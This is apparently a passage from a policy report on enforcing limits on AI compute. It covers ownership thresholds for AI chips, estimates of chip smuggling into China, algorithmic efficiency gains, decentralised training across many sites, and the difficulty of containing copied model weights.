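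Alexander replies that power will probably concentrate anyway if nobody intervenes, because one company may win the race and then either join forces with its government or fight it for control. The AI Futures Project hopes to spread power by making developers publish their algorithms and giving more countries a share of compute. It predicts that under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Alexander is less confident, and concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as its ban on training new models with public weights, and leave out the parts that spread it. This is a serious weakness, because the inspections would work equally well for such a government. His comparison with Xanax answers the fear of police raids much better than the fear of concentrated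 power.

### How small an owner the rules should cover

The amount of policing depends heavily on where the rules stop. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale AI computing. In early 2024 they put the price of renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations at no less than $100 million, which is out of reach for any individual or university laboratory. (Their assumptions of $5.60 an hour for each H100 and 30 percent of full speed imply more than $500 million.)

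Sastry and colleagues recommend other guardrails for the large owners who remain. Regulators should collect as little information as possible, perhaps only a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. They should use these controls only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, and review the thresholds at least once a year. The researchers also suggest judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

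The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a much lower limit. Its page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* suggests making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people. The page argues that a limit set too low would hold up some interesting projects, while one set too high "means everyone dies".

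Such a limit would be far harder to enforce than a rule for large data centres. Eight H100s fit in a single unit, so satellites could not detect an illegal ninth chip. The authorities would have to rely on sales records, tip-offs and searches of private premises. Random sampling would not help much either. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-3 needed. By Shavit's figures, catching runs of GPT-3's size among ten million H100s would take 2.43 million samples a year, or 2,430 inspectors at his rate of 1,000 chips each.

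The same page also calls for a ban on AI research, because better algorithms could eventually make large clusters unnecessary. A government could probably stop companies and universities from funding or publishing such work. But to stop people from doing it privately, it would have to monitor what they read, write and tell one another, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

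## What smuggling and cheaper training do to the contrast

American controls on chip sales to China, in force since October 2022, come closest to testing whether a government can keep AI chips from people who want them. Smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale. Developers also need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, which could eventually weaken a ban even without smuggling.

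### How many chips smugglers have moved

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Less than half of that median comes from known cases. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that total. In the larger one, American prosecutors allege that staff of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the authorities arrested one of the company's founders in March 2026 and that he has pleaded not guilty. The indictment explicitly alleges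 only that $510 million worth of the servers reached China, though other passages suggest that most of them did.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, so Epoch AI's model allows that anywhere from none to all of them went to China.

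Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first adjusted the known cases down for false or exaggerated allegations and then up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find similar rates, but it accepts that the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

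The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median for 2024 is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, at 169,000, but it uses part of the CNAS model, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

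More recent evidence shows that the trade has continued, but gives little indication of how large it is. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These sums are far smaller than those in the Supermicro case, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low.

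The argument from Prohibition predicts much of this. An H100 costs about $40,000, and smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times their original price. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the United States restricted another chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally. Enforcement is growing in response. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, and for enough staff to double its export-control workforce.

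### What a shared ban would change

Chip smugglers, unlike bootleggers, can't make the product they sell. Every smuggled Nvidia chip came out of a licensed factory. The trade is closer to the diversion of prescription painkillers than to moonshine (this report's own comparison), and smugglers would run short of new chips if the factories stopped production or sold only to buyers whom inspectors could check. Large orders also attract attention. Gerut describes an alleged attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million, which one company's compliance checks stopped.

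Export controls are also one-sided. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising them online in 2024. If China also enforced a ban, its police could close that market. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which criticizes the American approach, argues that rules each country sets alone leave gaps between jurisdictions, where people tend to evade them.

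A shared ban would still not be enough by itself. Nearly every government bans cocaine, and the trade is growing. A shared chip ban might work better if two governments were willing to enforce it, because a few factories, such as TSMC's, make the chips, while coca growing and drug production are not concentrated in this way.

The chips already in China would remain a problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that smuggled chips often lack the sales records that inspectors would use to find them. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Smugglers would then be supplying a government that had promised to enforce the ban.

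Even a small leak could matter, because 660,000 H100s running together at 30 percent of full speed could carry out 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about that much computation, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. But the chips would draw several hundred megawatts, so satellites could probably find the site. A hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to do the same amount of computation.

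The smuggling record is therefore strong evidence that smugglers can get chips past one country's export controls, and that a later ban would begin with many untracked chips. It is much weaker evidence about how many new chips would be smuggled if both governments wanted to prevent it.

### Stronger cannabis and more efficient algorithms

Prohibition can also change the product. Michael Pollan's book *The Botany of Desire* describes how drug laws led growers to breed much stronger cannabis, since a stronger plant delivers more per gram smuggled. One critic of limits on AI cites the book and expects chip limits to push developers towards better algorithms in the same way. Big companies can currently solve many problems by adding chips, so they may have neglected some ways to use fewer. AI development might also move to small groups that nobody is watching.

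Sastry and colleagues accept that scrutiny of large training runs could encourage research into efficiency, but they describe the incentives for it as "already very strong". A company that halves the compute it needs can train a better model on the chips it has. This is a reasonable answer, though scrutiny could still strengthen those incentives. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less compute than its American rivals, came close behind OpenAI on some tests. This shows that a lab short of chips can do well, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's efficiency was caused by the shortage.

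Their other reply is that efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but the most capable models still need the most compute. Companies have spent their savings on bigger training runs. The compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could repeat GPT-4's training run 23 times a month.

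That reply works well for a regulator who wants to watch the leading companies. It works much less well for a ban, which tries to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability. If a model above that level is dangerous, it remains dangerous when it becomes cheap to train, whether or not something better exists. The speed of algorithmic progress therefore matters a great deal, and researchers disagree about it:

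- A 2024 analysis of 231 language models found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts. That is a reduction of about 2.7 times a year.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into one scale of ability. They estimate a reduction of about 6 times a year, but their range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50, largely because they had only three families of models from which to work out how much extra compute helps.
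- Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

The table below, calculated for this report, shows how long it would be before a small cluster could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. It assumes the cluster trains for up to a year at 30 percent of full speed.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Wait for 1,000 H100s | Wait for 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4 years | 10.4 years |
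| 3 times | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.0 years |

The calculation ignores memory limits, which would make small clusters less useful, and faster chips, which would make them more useful. It also assumes that progress would continue at the same rate under a ban, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from growing training runs. In its reconstruction, 88 percent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If the benefit of such changes depends on scale, a ban that stopped runs from growing would slow the gains too, and small clusters would get less from them.

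The analogy with cannabis is therefore partly right. Training is quickly becoming more efficient even without a ban. A ban might speed this up by making chips scarce, or slow it down by ending large experiments and their funding. Either way, a fixed threshold would probably not last. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some AI research, which would be hard to police, to hold back progress for more than a few months.

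### Training across many sites

Someone with too few chips in one place might link many small clusters instead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates companies that connect their own data centres from projects that pool computers contributed by many owners. A ban could deal with the companies fairly easily, because their sites are large and their owners are known. It would be harder for a ban to deal with the pooled projects, which this report calls "decentralised training".

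The main obstacle to training a model across many sites is communication. Chips normally exchange updates after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 that way over typical home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed. These methods are somewhat less efficient, and the loss grows as more sites join.

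The largest run of this kind so far produced a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and found it broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Multiplying weights by tokens by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 0.095 percent of Grok 4's run, which matches the figure of about 0.1 percent that Alexander gives on Astral Codex Ten. As he notes, the project also used AI chips. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are faster than H100s, so a register of AI chips should have included all of them.

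Consumer hardware is much further behind. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics processors. The system achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, even though machines joined and left throughout. But the run used only about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.005 percent of Grok 4's training compute.

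Alexander also repeats an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. He gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible for average devices. If the world has roughly eight billion devices, that share is 400 to 800 million. To match Grok 4's training run in 100 days, each would have to average between about 70 and 145 billion operations a second, or around a tenth of the peak speed of a device that can do a trillion operations a second.

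Gaming computers make the estimate look less reassuring. If the system that Avraham and colleagues built could grow without losing efficiency, about 2.6 million similar machines could match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. That is well under 1 percent of the world's devices. Recruiting millions of owners in secret would still be very hard, and nobody has shown that the method works at anything near that scale.

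Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but thought they were unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. A ban would make catching up easier by holding the frontier still. At twentyfold growth a year, decentralised runs would pass 10²⁶ FLOP less than two years after Covenant-72B. That growth might well slow, since even at its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though skilled operators might disguise it.

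### Copying a finished model

The contrast with drugs is much weaker once a model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, as Barnett notes, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Someone with a copy of a model can use it indefinitely, whereas a drug user has to keep buying more.

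Deleting a forbidden model would not reliably undo the damage, because developers make many copies during training and one government has no proven way to show another that it has destroyed them all. To stop people from using a leaked model, the authorities would have to monitor even small clusters, which would make the job much more like drug enforcement. Sastry and colleagues point out that serving thousands of users still takes thousands of chips, so a regulator could find the biggest operators, but that would not help if a few copies were enough to cause a catastrophe.

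Companies, most of them Chinese, have already released many capable "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. On Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to match Claude Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's most capable models, in 6 to 12 months if trends held. If a ban came only after a dangerous model appeared, anyone might therefore be able to download a similar model within months.

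Recent open-weight models, however, cost more than $100 million to train, and the supply depends on a few large companies continuing to give them away. Alexander thinks American rules against hosting Chinese models would do little, but that China could stop its own companies from producing more. Neither government could recall copies that people have already downloaded.
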